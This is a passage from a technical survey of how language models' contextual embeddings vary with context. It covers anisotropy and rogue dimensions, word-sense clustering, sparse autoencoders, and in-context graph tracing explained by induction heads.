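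Self-similarity can be turned into a genuine share. Scale every vector to length 1. The variance of a set of such vectors is 1 minus the squared length of their mean, and with many instances that squared length is close to their average cosine similarity. The variance within a word is therefore about $1-\mathrm{SelfSim}(w)$, and the total variance is about $1-B$. If $\overline{\mathrm{SelfSim}}$ is the average over words, weighted by how often they occur, the share of variance within words is

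$$\frac{1-\overline{\mathrm{SelfSim}}}{1-B}.$$

This is the part that averaging over instances would remove. Three invented layers show how it differs from the adjusted self-similarity:

| Random words ($B$) | Same word | Adjusted self-similarity | Share within words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 50% |
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 50% |

Context accounts for half of the variance in all three cases, but the adjusted self-similarity falls almost to zero as anisotropy grows. In GPT-2's last layer, random words had a similarity of almost 1, so the adjusted self-similarity was bound to be close to 0 however much each word's vectors varied with context.

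The trend across layers has better support. Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2024), in *Norm of Mean Contextualized Embeddings Determines their Variance*, split the variance of several Transformers' hidden states into variance between tokens and variance within each token across contexts. The within-token share grew with depth. This agrees with the 2019 finding and doesn't depend on subtracting a cosine baseline.

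### A few dimensions can dominate the result

A single dimension can make a whole vector space anisotropic. Suppose every vector in the toy model had a third number, equal to 20 for all words. The cosine similarity between "river" (0,2,20) and "money" (2,0,20) would then be 0.99 instead of 0, although the difference between the two vectors would be unchanged.

Timkey and van Schijndel looked for such dimensions in four Transformers with vectors of 768 numbers. A cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension, $u_iv_i/(\|u\|\|v\|)$, so they averaged each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In an evenly anisotropic model, every dimension would contribute about the same amount. Instead, one dimension contributed most of the total:

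| Model | Average cosine of random tokens | Part due to the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% |
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% |
| word2vec | 0.130 | 3% |

Timkey and van Schijndel call these *rogue dimensions*. In XLNet's last layer, the largest one has an average value of 180, while the others average about −0.08.

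Rogue dimensions can change which pairs of representations look most similar, because their values are large and also vary a lot. If the values were large but constant, they would raise every cosine similarity without changing the ranking. After one dimension was removed from layer 11 of BERT, the new cosine similarities explained only about 5% of the variance in the old ones, so mostly different pairs now looked similar.

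The models' predictions seem to depend on these dimensions much less than cosine similarity does. Timkey and van Schijndel set each dimension to zero in turn and measured how much the predictions changed. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the dominant dimensions had very little effect. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. The dominant dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input, which researchers rarely mean when they ask about context.

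They then repeated the 2019 measurements without the five largest contributors in each layer. Anisotropy was never above 0.25 in any layer of any of the four models. Self-similarity was high throughout, even in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where instances of the same word had previously looked no more alike than random tokens. Those layers therefore do preserve a word's identity, contrary to the impression of almost complete context dependence. Intra-sentence similarity now rose steadily with depth and looked much the same across models, so rogue dimensions probably caused much of the apparent contrast between BERT and GPT-2. (ELMo wasn't among the models.)

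Deleting dimensions is a crude correction. The alternative that worked best was standardization, which puts every dimension on the same scale:

$$z_i=\frac{x_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i},$$

where $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are the mean and standard deviation of dimension $i$ over a large text. To test it, Timkey and van Schijndel compared averaged word vectors with people's ratings of how similar pairs of words are. Standardization improved the match in all but the early layers of BERT, and the last layers then did about as well as the middle ones. Subtracting the mean alone wasn't enough for the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, because their rogue dimensions still had a very large variance.

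Switching to Euclidean distance doesn't help. In XLNet's last layer, that distance also depended almost entirely on one dimension. Splitting variance into within-word and between-word parts can be distorted in the same way, since it sums squared distances.

### Measurements on newer models

Newer models differ widely in how large their hidden-state values become. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and values in Llama-3-8B that grow gradually to 30 or 40 in the last layers.

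In models with such extreme values in their middle layers, one or two components account for 50 to 90% of the variance at those depths, while in the more even models it takes hundreds to account for that much. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) compares the embeddings of six recent models and finds that those of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B are about 60 times more anisotropic than the next highest. A baseline from one model therefore can't be used for another.

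Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, studied Llama models after extra training that let each token draw on the words to its right as well as its left. That change alone made random words more similar in every layer, so a similarity baseline measured on the original model can't be reused for the retrained one. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) points out that IsoScore\*, a common summary of anisotropy, measures how much anisotropy there is but not which directions are responsible.

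The pattern across layers also varies between models. In models studied in 2019, anisotropy generally grew towards the output. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) cites an analysis of newer models in which it peaks in the middle layers and then partly recedes. The same work finds that hidden states for different inputs can be clearly separate even when anisotropy is high, so a high cosine similarity doesn't mean the model has lost the distinction between two contexts.

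Researchers disagree about what causes anisotropy, the tendency of representations to point in similar directions. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) reports it in Transformers for several kinds of data and argues that attention produces it, because queries and keys drift along a shared direction that allows sharper attention. *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech* (2025) finds an average similarity of 0.46 between random vectors in wav2vec2, a Transformer for speech. But attention can't be the only cause, because *Lost in State Space* (2026) reports an average similarity of 0.9999 for the raw internal states of Mamba-130M, a language model without attention.

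Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent measurement of self-similarity in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. They tested ten models, from BERT to Qwen3.6-27B and OLMo 3-32B, on 800 words of 16 kinds, including names, pronouns, prepositions, and common and rare nouns. They put every word into the same 128 sentence templates and calculated the cosine similarity among each word's 128 vectors.

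They also estimated how much information each word carries by itself. They asked the model 150 questions about every word, such as which gender it suggests, and measured how much the answers differed from the average answers for all words. The answers for specific words such as "Newton" generally differed more from the average than those for vague or frequent words. In most models and layers, words that carried less information varied more with context.

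This result refines Ethayarajh's 2019 explanation, which attributed the variation in words like "the" to the variety of contexts they appear in. Cho and colleagues gave every word the same contexts and still found large differences, so some words must be more susceptible to context than others. The pattern also held when they used only two-token words, and when they removed ungrammatical sentences. Their main analysis doesn't subtract a baseline for anisotropy. Subtracting one wouldn't change a correlation within one layer, because every word's value would fall by the same amount, but rogue dimensions could still affect the correlation.

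How much a word's representation changes also depends on which word comes before it. Cho and colleagues ran a model on pairs such as "Newton, he", saved the hidden state of the second word, and inserted it in place of that word's ordinary hidden state in a set of questions. They used the change in the model's answers to measure how much the first word had altered the second. The effect was larger when the two words matched: names altered the pronoun of the same gender more, and animate nouns altered "who" more than "which". A single self-similarity score per word averages over these differences.

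*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) groups hidden states by the token that comes next in the text and measures how much they vary within each group. In models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 families, 79 to 91% of the variance near the output lies within these groups, apart from GPT-2 XL at 69%, with no consistent trend by model size. Because the states are not grouped by the token they belong to, these percentages don't show how much the vectors of one token vary with context.

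The distinction matters most in later layers. *Emergent Causal-Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a sharp transition from early layers that depend directly on the input context to later layers geared to the upcoming prediction. Some of the variation in a word's late-layer vectors may therefore reflect the model's prediction of what comes next more than the word's meaning in context.

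### Following a vector as the sentence grows

Self-similarity compares finished contexts. Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, instead track how one token's vector moves as each word is added. They run the model on the first word of a sentence, then the first two, and so on. If $c_i$ is the context after $i$ words, the *incremental contextual displacement* of token $w$ is

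$$d_i=h(w,c_i)-h(w,c_{i-1}).$$

Most of the work uses RoBERTa, a variant of BERT that also has no left-to-right mask, so each new word can change the vectors of all the earlier words.

The main test uses garden-path sentences, which invite a wrong first reading. In "The committee mentioned the issue would cause a problem at the meeting", a reader may take "the issue" as the thing mentioned until "would" shows that it begins a new clause. Adding "that" after "mentioned" prevents the mistake. Storer and Zimmerman compared the vectors for such sentences with those for their unambiguous versions. The vectors were identical until the wording diverged, differed most around the ambiguous words, and were closer again by the end.

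Some of that pattern would probably appear with any extra word, because one word is a larger share of a four-word text than of a twelve-word one. The evidence is stronger from a small neural network trained to distinguish the two kinds of sentence using the displacements of a marker that RoBERTa places at the start of every input. The network was right about 98.5% of the time on held-out sentences from the same collection and 99.8% on a second collection. It did almost as well with the displacements of the first ordinary word (97.8% and 99.7%), so even a word far from the ambiguity carries information about it.

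When Storer and Zimmerman shuffled the order of the displacements and retrained the network, accuracy fell to about 56%. They take this as evidence that the network relies on the shape of the path, not just on the presence of "that" in the unambiguous versions. But "that" tends to appear at a predictable point in the sentence, and shuffling also removes this clue. Comparing unambiguous sentences with and without "that" would be a better control.

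Simpler summaries of the path separate garden-path from unambiguous sentences poorly. *Gross turbulence* is the total distance a vector travels, *net turbulence* is the distance between its start and end, and *stability* is net divided by gross. If "bank" moved from (2,2) to (1.5,2.5) and then to (2.5,1.5), its gross turbulence would be 2.12, its net turbulence 0.71 and its stability 0.33. Neither gross turbulence (p = 0.21) nor stability (p = 0.08) differed significantly between the two types of sentence. Multiplying stability by the number of steps gave a significant difference (p = 0.02), but this makes the score depend on sentence length.

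The method also needs its own baseline. Storer and Zimmerman added random tokens to an input containing "bank", and RoBERTa's vector for the word kept moving even after more than 200 of them, when a few more would hardly change how a reader understood the word. DeBERTa, a related model that stores position separately, showed no obvious link between context length and how far the vector moved. One remedy Storer and Zimmerman propose is to divide each displacement by the average displacement for contexts of the same length.

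## Does a model hold a few senses of a word, or a continuum of uses?

A word's contextual embeddings might form a handful of separate clusters, one for each dictionary sense, in which case the word needs only one prototype per sense. Or they might spread out continuously, with boundaries between senses that exist only in the dictionary. Any short list of prototypes would then lose distinctions that the model encodes.

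Dictionary senses are an uncertain standard for answering this question. *What are the Goals of Distributional Semantics?* (2020) quotes the lexicographer Sue Atkins as saying "I don't believe in word senses" and cites research in which the uses of some words didn't form discrete clusters. *RAW-C* (2021), which introduces a set of human ratings of ambiguous words, calls it an open question how far people's own knowledge of word senses is continuous or categorical.

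### Evidence for clusters

In *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019) collected 1,000 Wikipedia sentences containing a given word and plotted BERT's vectors for that word in two dimensions. The vectors for "die" fell into well-separated groups for three of its meanings.

They then tested the vectors on word sense disambiguation, the task of choosing the right dictionary sense for a word in a sentence. They trained on SemCor, a set of texts in which people have marked the sense of each word. They averaged the vectors for each sense's instances, then gave each new instance the sense with the nearest average. This scored 71.1, compared with 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense.

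*Does BERT Make Any Sense?* (2019) gives each instance of a word the most common sense among its nearest labelled neighbours, without averaging. According to *BERT Has Uncommon Sense* (2021), this simple method set new records on two standard tests. Some senses formed clearly separable clusters in BERT's space, but not in those of the other models compared. The method gave one instance of "bank" the wrong sense because its nearest neighbour came from a sentence with the same military setting. It also confused two senses of "watch" that people find hard to tell apart, "look attentively" and "follow with the eyes or the mind".

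But good disambiguation doesn't require clusters. Suppose a word's vectors were spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1, with the lower half labelled as one sense and the upper half as another. The averages for the two senses would be 0.25 and 0.75, so assigning each use to the nearest average would always give the right sense. The labels would also explain 75% of the variance, although the line has no gap. The plots are better evidence of gaps, but they were made with UMAP, which prioritises keeping near neighbours together and can exaggerate the space between groups. A few distinct senses differ from a continuum in that uses falling between senses are rare.

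### Uses that fall between senses

The answer depends largely on how a word's senses are related. *Homonyms* have unrelated meanings, as with "match", which can mean a stick for lighting fires or a sporting contest. *Polysemous* words have related meanings. For example, "newspaper" can refer to the organisation that employs an editor, the printed object on a table, or the content someone reads.

Haber and Poesio (2021), in *Patterns of Lexical Ambiguity in Contextualised Language Models*, wrote short sentences for 28 polysemous nouns, some of which also have an unrelated meaning. They asked people how similar the word's meaning was in each pair of sentences, and compared the ratings with cosine similarities from the larger version of BERT:

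| Two uses of a word | People's rating (0 to 1) | BERT Large (cosine) |
|---|---|---|
| Same sense | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Related senses | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Unrelated meanings | 0.17 | 0.44 |

Related senses fall between the extremes in both columns, and in BERT they are much closer to "same sense". Haber and Poesio could group the vectors by sense for homonyms and some types of polysemy, but consistently failed for other types. Averaging the static vectors of the words in the sentences gave about the same similarity in every row (0.55 to 0.60), so the result doesn't just reflect which words the sentences contained. They had to leave out GPT-2 because it processes text left to right and their sentences began with phrases like "The newspaper", so the noun got an identical vector every time.

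Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan (2020), in *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge*, asked people to arrange senses in space by how related they are. They found the same contrast in BERT, where the unrelated senses of words like "bat" were reliably further apart than the related senses of words like "chicken" (the animal and the meat).

People may draw sharper boundaries than models do. In *Evaluating Contextualized Representations of (Spanish) Ambiguous Words* (2024), people rated how related two uses of a word were, and their ratings depended overwhelmingly on whether the uses had the same sense. Similarity scores from BERT-type models correlated with these ratings but had systematic errors.

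Even when a word keeps the same sense, its vectors vary across sentences. *Let's Play Mono-Poly* (Garí Soler and Apidianaki, 2021) measured self-similarity, or how alike a word's vectors are across ten sentences, for 418 words with one sense and 418 with several. In BERT, it was highest for the one-sense words and lowest for polysemous words whose sentences covered as many senses as possible. Polysemous words used in the same sense in all ten sentences fell in between. Garí Soler and Apidianaki suggest that the vectors for one sense of a polysemous word vary more than those for a one-sense word because polysemous words occur in more varied contexts during training.

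Added context can also move a word's vector part of the way from one sense to another, though usually not far enough to cross over. Coenen and colleagues took about 25,000 pairs of SemCor sentences that use the same word in different senses, such as "went to London" and "went prone on his stomach", and joined each pair with "and". The ratio of the word's similarity to the average vector for its own sense to its similarity to the average for the other sense was 1.43 in separate sentences and 1.28 in joined ones. Joining a random sentence instead made no difference. The share of instances closer to the wrong sense rose from 2.4% in separate sentences to 8.2% in joined pairs.

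### Function words, and a division into two scales

Words like "to" and "the" are the hardest case for the view that a model holds a few senses of each word, because they have low self-similarity without having many senses. In *Latent Topology Induction for Understanding Contextualized Representations*, Fu and Lapata (2022) fitted 2,000 landmark vectors to BERT's representations of a collection of online discussions. They assigned every instance of every word to a landmark and looked at which landmarks words like these were assigned to.

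At BERT's input layer, most function words belonged to a few very common landmarks, which they rarely shared with nouns or verbs. At the last layer, they were spread across all the landmarks and shared them with content words. The dollar sign also moved, from a landmark it shared with "size", "type" and "numbers" at the input layer to one it shared with "money", "cost" and "pay" at the last layer.

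This shows that the representations of function words reflect much of their context. It can't show whether the space has natural clusters, because Fu and Lapata chose the number of landmarks themselves and the method would divide any space into that many. Some of their other results also need caution, because landmarks made of random numbers matched standard parts of speech for 53% of word occurrences, the same share as for BERT's last layer.

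The two pictures can both hold, at different scales. Inside one of the three clusters for "die", Coenen and colleagues found a gradual ordering by how many people died. The variance within a word can be split again to express this. If $\mu_{ws}$ is the average of the $n_{ws}$ instances of word $w$ in sense $s$, then

$$\frac{1}{n_w}\sum_i\|h(w,c_i)-\mu_w\|^2=\sum_s\frac{n_{ws}}{n_w}\|\mu_{ws}-\mu_w\|^2+\frac{1}{n_w}\sum_s\sum_{i\in s}\|h(w,c_i)-\mu_{ws}\|^2.$$

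Keeping one prototype per sense preserves the first term on the right and loses the second. The first term should be large for a homonym like "match". For "the", nearly all the variation is in the second term, so adding more senses would hardly help.

### How much of the similarity comes from the word itself?

In BERT Large, even unrelated meanings of a word had a similarity of 0.44. Some of that similarity could come from anisotropy and some from the word form, which the instances share regardless of meaning. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) set out to measure the effect of form.

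Many individual neurons, the units inside each layer's feed-forward network, respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is *superposition*, meaning that a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so concepts have to share them. But a neuron that responds to both a lender and a riverside may simply be responding to the word "bank".

To separate the two explanations, Ait Hou and Hwa took 407 nouns and verbs from SemCor, each with two clearly different senses, and compared neuron activity at the target word in four kinds of sentence pair:

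| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Same word** | "bank" (money) twice | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river) |
| **Different word** | a word and its synonym | two unrelated words |

The comparison covered nine models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2 with 70 billion. The others were ELECTRA, two sizes of GPT-2, three of Pythia and the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. In all nine, the same word with different meanings produced more similar activity than different words with the same meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same-word pairs and 0.076 for the same-meaning pairs.

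Their summary measure divides this gap by the full range between the extreme conditions:

$$R_{\mathrm{lex}}=\frac{M_{\text{same word, different meaning}}-M_{\text{different word, same meaning}}}{M_{\text{same word, same meaning}}-M_{\text{different word, different meaning}}},$$

where $M$ is the average similarity. $R_{\mathrm{lex}}$ is easy to misread as the share of overlap due to word form. Suppose that sharing a form adds $f$ to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds $m$, and the two don't interact. Then $R_{\mathrm{lex}}=(f-m)/(f+m)$, and the share due to form is $f/(f+m)=(1+R_{\mathrm{lex}})/2$. A value of 0 means that form and meaning matter equally.

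| Model | $R_{\mathrm{lex}}$, first layer | Lowest $R_{\mathrm{lex}}$ reported | Share due to form at the lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.21 | 60% |
| ELECTRA | 0.69 | 0.25 | 63% |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.74 | 0.29 | 65% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.75 | 0.27 | 64% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.91 | 0.29 | 64% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.91 | 0.25 | 63% |

So form accounts for most of the extra overlap even where its influence is weakest. These shares are accurate only if form and meaning do not interact. Ait Hou and Hwa report interactions below 0.04 in every model. A value of 0.04 is small compared with the similarities in some models, but it is about as large as the whole gap in the 70-billion-parameter model. Synonyms are also rarely perfect substitutes, so the comparison probably understates the effect of meaning.

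They argue that the effect isn't merely left over from the input, because in left-to-right models $R_{\mathrm{lex}}$ is slightly higher in the first layer than in the raw token embeddings (0.735 against 0.713 in GPT-2 Small). But it falls to 0.63 by the next layer, so it seems more likely that the word's identity enters with the token and context gradually outweighs it.

Fewer than 1% of the neurons in the smaller models were *sense-selective*, meaning that their activity differed by more than two standard deviations between a word's two senses. To test whether these neurons matter, Ait Hou and Hwa fixed groups of them at their average activity in GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which rises when a model predicts text less well. Fixing the neurons selective for one sense (sense B) raised perplexity by 2.62 on sentences with that sense and by 0.10 on sentences with the other. The result for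 sense A is weaker, because perplexity rose by 0.55 but fixing random neurons lowered it by a similar amount.

*Sense-blind* neurons, whose activity hardly differs between a word's senses, together still carry some information about which sense is meant. On a separate set of 20 nouns, a probe on the least selective neurons in GPT-2 identified the sense 83.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% for a probe on the most selective ones.

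Some supposed superposition may be a response to word form. Ait Hou and Hwa found that, for inputs containing words with several senses, about 57% of the pairs that activated a supposedly overloaded neuron shared a word, though they don't present this as a rate for all inputs. Their correction for word form reclassified only 6.5% to 10.4% of the flagged neurons in GPT-2, which they regard as a lower bound.

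They also report that word form occupies a small subspace. Removing 20 of GPT-2's 3,072 neuron dimensions lowered $R_{\mathrm{lex}}$ from 0.65 to 0.41, and removing 50 reversed the gap. But in the same results, removing 20 dimensions made different senses of a word more alike and synonyms less alike. That would widen the gap rather than narrow it, so the signs of these changes are probably swapped.

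### Do sparse autoencoders separate senses?

Researchers train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) hoping that each feature will stand for one concept. If they do, a word's senses should activate different features. Ait Hou and Hwa tested this with two public SAEs for GPT-2, with about 32,000 and 128,000 features. They counted a feature as active for a word if it fired on more than 30% of the sentences for at least one sense, and as sense-blind if it fired for both senses at about the same strength.

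| GPT-2 layer | Sense-blind share, 32,000 features | Sense-blind share, 128,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.7% | 32.6% |
| 2 | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| 5 | 24.1% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 17.7% | 22.4% |
| 11 | 28.9% | 25.9% |

With the smaller dictionary, 18 to 32% of active features per layer didn't distinguish the senses. A dictionary four times larger slightly raised this share in four of the five layers. In Pythia-410M, the share ranged from 19 to 36%.

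Some of these features may not encode word form, contrary to Ait Hou and Hwa's conclusion. Their main example is a feature that was sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and fired on 47.5% of all inputs. A feature that responds to so many words can't identify any one of them. It may track something unrelated to sense, such as grammar or position, in which case it should respond the same way to both senses of a word.

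*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) used a stricter test, based only on the word's strongest feature. The test has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, half with the same meaning and half with different meanings. An SAE passes if the word's strongest feature is the same across a pair when the meaning is the same, and different when the meaning is different.

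| Public SAE for | Correct overall | Same meaning, same feature | Different meaning, different feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 66% | 94% | 38% |
| Pythia-70M | 51% | 72% | 32% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52% | 74% | 30% |

In GPT-2, the strongest feature was the same for 62% of the pairs with different meanings. The SAEs for the other two models did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-2's 62% failure rate is much higher than the 18 to 32% that Ait Hou and Hwa found, but the two results are compatible if a word's strongest feature tends to reflect its form while weaker ones reflect its sense.

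One of Minegishi and colleagues' examples supports this. They looked at which tokens the strongest features make more likely. For "space", the tokens matched the senses, with "shuttle" and "gravity" for outer space and "occupied" and "vacated" for a gap. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the top three tokens were "oons", "istics" and "oon", which complete "balloons", "ballistics" and "balloon".

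Larger dictionaries improved accuracy only up to a point. In SAEs that Minegishi and colleagues trained on GPT-2's layer 4, accuracy rose from 60% with 8 features per input dimension to 66% with 32, and was still 66% with 128. In layer 6, it rose from 64% with 32 features per input dimension to 67% with 128. These results agree fairly well with Ait Hou and Hwa's comparison of dictionary sizes.

Newer designs that reconstruct hidden states more accurately for a given number of active features did worse than the original design. The test's F1 score, which combines two measures of how well shared features indicate shared meanings, was 0.76 for the original in layer 4 and at most 0.67 for the alternatives. An SAE that always had the same strongest feature would also score 0.67. One version nearly did this, with the same strongest feature in over 99% of pairs regardless of meaning.

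Minegishi and colleagues also found that different senses of a word were further apart in SAE features than in GPT-2's hidden states, and took this as a sign that SAEs disentangle meanings. But vectors that are mostly zeros tend to have lower cosine similarities in general. Without the same comparison for pairs that share a meaning, the larger distance is only weak evidence that SAEs separate senses.

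### What one instance of "bank" contains

The paragraph about Maya and the four banks, from Liu and Han's *ICA Lens*, shows what a hidden state contains besides a word's sense. *ICA Lens* uses independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions along which the tokens' scores are as far from a bell curve as possible. Such directions often have scores near zero for most tokens and large scores for a few, which makes them easier to interpret. ICA finds at most as many directions as the hidden state has dimensions, so it doesn't need a large dictionary.

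Liu and Han labelled a random sample of 150 components from three models by looking at the highest-scoring tokens and testing the components on new sentences. They were highly confident in 127 labels. Only 54 components responded mainly to particular words. Others responded to short phrases, sentence structure, the genre of the text or repetition of earlier text.

These were the five strongest components of each "bank" at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with a question mark where they had no label:

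| Instance | Strongest components |
|---|---|
| "stopped at the bank" | Financial; place or building; early in the document; follows "the"; currency |
| "sitting on the grassy bank" | Water; follows "on"; financial; place or building; place or location |
| "first a bank with counters" | Financial; follows "a"; place or building; ?; water |
| "then a bank of earth" | Place or building; follows "a"; financial; repetition; company or brand |

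Each vector combines a word's sense with its local syntax (such as "follows 'a'") and discourse information (its position in the document, or whether it repeats an earlier word). A component like "follows 'a'" would count as sense-blind in Ait Hou and Hwa's test, even though its label is clear.

The financial component is among the top five for all four instances, including both riverbanks. The left-to-right mask accounts for this in the last instance, because "earth" comes after "bank". It explains the grassy bank less easily, because "river" and "grassy" come before the word. The financial component in that instance may reflect the word's most common meaning, or the cheque and the cash at the start of the paragraph. Conversely, the third instance, a financial bank, has a water component.

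By layer 10, the strongest components of the grassy bank are about crouching or sitting, body movement, being on something, fields and spacious rooms. None are about finance, whereas the bank of earth still has components for departments and investment. A dictionary would give both instances the same sense, but they share only one of their five strongest components at that layer, the one for areas and fields.

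## Can a context give a familiar word a new meaning inside the model?

In the "bank" examples, the context selects between meanings that the model learned in training. A context can also give a familiar word a role it has never had, such as when a message announces a new product called Strawberry. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied such changes in *ICLR* (short for "in-context learning of representations"), using a task called *graph tracing*. They gave familiar words positions in an arbitrary network, or graph, and looked for that graph in a model's hidden states.

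### A random walk over familiar words

The experiment had five steps:

1. Park and colleagues placed 16 common words, such as "apple", "bird", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. Words directly beside, above or below each other counted as neighbours.
2. A program started at one word and kept moving to a random neighbour, which produced a long list of words.
3. Llama-3.1-8B, a left-to-right model with 32 layers, processed the list. The input contained no description of the grid.
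4. For each word, they averaged the hidden states of its instances among the last 50 tokens. The result is a prototype that covers only the recent part of one kind of context.
5. They used PCA to reduce each average to two numbers and plotted the 16 points.

As the list grew longer, the points at layer 26 formed a recognisable grid, with neighbouring words side by side. Rings and honeycombs appeared in the same way, and smaller Llama and Gemma models gave similar results. On one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their ordinary meanings would suggest. By layer 26 they were almost opposite each other, matching their places on the ring.

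The days of the week were a harder test, because models already represent them in a circle in calendar order. Park and colleagues put the days on a new ring that linked only non-consecutive days. The first two principal components still showed the calendar circle, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Since components are ranked by variance, calendar order still accounted for more of the difference between the vectors. Even so, with enough context the model's predictions followed the new ring.

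### Dirichlet energy

Judging a plot by eye is unreliable, so Park and colleagues also measured *Dirichlet energy*, the sum of squared distances between the vectors of neighbouring words:

$$E=\sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j}\|h_i-h_j\|^2,$$

where $h_i$ is the average vector for word $i$. (Their formula counts every pair twice, which doubles all the values.) A low energy means that neighbours have similar vectors.

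For example, four words could form a ring in the order apple, bird, sand, math, and back to apple. If their vectors start at the corners of a square in the wrong order, with apple = (1,1), bird = (−1,−1), sand = (−1,1) and math = (1,−1), the squared distances along the ring are 8, 4, 8 and 4. The energy is their sum, 24. If bird and sand swap places, the words lie around the square in ring order, each squared distance is 4, and the energy falls to 16.

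The energy would also fall if the vectors moved closer together. It is zero when all four words have the same vector, although such vectors contain no information about the ring. Park and colleagues point out that this can't have happened, because the words stayed distinct in the plots. They also repeated the measurement on standardized vectors, which can't all lie at one point, and got similar but noisier results.

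Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, used two other safeguards. They divided the energy by the sum of squared distances over all pairs of words, neighbours or not. They also calculated a distance correlation, which compares the distances between vectors with the number of steps between the words in the graph. The four-word ring shows why both are useful:

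| Position of the four vectors | Energy | Normalized energy | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, wrong order | 24 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Square, ring order | 16 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Square, wrong order, a tenth of the size | 0.24 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Apple and math at (1,0), bird and sand at (−1,0) | 8 | 0.50 | 0.5 |
| All at one point | 0 | undefined | undefined |

Normalizing corrects for the shrunken square but doesn't detect the partial collapse in the fourth row, where two pairs of neighbours have merged. The distance correlation does detect that collapse.

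### How the change depends on context length

Park and colleagues measured accuracy as the total probability the model gave to valid next words. Accuracy rose slowly at first, then much faster beyond a certain context length, which was longer for larger grids. The change is more a bend in the curve than a jump. In all the models and tasks they plotted, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise rapidly. They suggest that the model first finds the structure of the graph and then uses it to predict.

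They considered whether the model might just be copying neighbours from earlier in the list. If it needed to see a word only once to copy perfectly, its expected accuracy after $l$ tokens with $n$ words would be

$$1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^{l}.$$

For 50 words, that is 64% after 50 tokens and 87% after 100. The model's curve had a different shape, and requiring two occurrences didn't fix the mismatch. But this comparison rules out only copying that works perfectly from the first or second example. Copying that becomes more reliable with more examples could also produce a slow start and a faster rise.

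A preliminary intervention suggested that the model uses the geometry. Park and colleagues changed the first two principal components of the hidden state of the last word in the list to match those of another word. The model's top prediction was then a neighbour of that other word 61% of the time on the ring and 57% on the grid, compared with 20% and 17% without the change. Changing three components raised the figures to 77% and 68%, while random changes had no such effect.

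These components therefore influence the next prediction, but this doesn't show that the model uses a map of the graph. Giving "apple" the coordinates of "sand" may just make the model process "apple" as "sand", and a model that copies from the context would then predict a word that had followed "sand".

### Copying by induction heads

Models have a well-known mechanism for this kind of copying. Suppose that "apple bird" occurred earlier in the text and the current word is "apple" again. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes how two attention layers can predict "bird":

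1. In the first layer, a *previous-token head* moves information about "apple" into the hidden state of "bird", the word after it.
2. In the second, an *induction head* at the new "apple" finds the position that contains information about a preceding "apple". It retrieves "bird" from there, and the model predicts it.

The two kinds of head together form an induction circuit, which needs more than one layer because "bird" and the second "apple" have no information in common at the start. In graph tracing, any word that followed "apple" before is a neighbour of "apple", so copying that word always gives a valid answer and the model doesn't need to work out the rest of the graph. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) reports a small Transformer that learned to answer questions about adjacent items perfectly with an induction circuit, but couldn't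 infer the order of items further apart.

Arditi's ICLR Blogposts article *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) tested this explanation on the grid task. Arditi ranked the 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B by how much they behave like each kind of head on repeated random text, then set the outputs of the top-ranked ones to zero:

| Heads removed | Accuracy (approximate) | Grid in the plot |
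|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Present |
| 32 random heads | 0.85 | Not reported |
| Top 32 induction heads | 0.40 | Present |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 0.30 | Disrupted |

Both kinds of head matter for the predictions, but only the previous-token heads seem necessary for the grid. Arditi proposes that these heads mix each word's vector with that of the word before it, which is always a neighbour in a random walk. Averaged over many instances, a word's vector then contains part of each neighbour's vector.

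The four-word ring shows how much this mixing can do. Start with unrelated vectors: apple = (1,0,0,0), bird = (0,1,0,0), sand = (0,0,1,0) and math = (0,0,0,1). All pairs are equally far apart, with a squared distance of 2. Now add to each word the average of its two neighbours:

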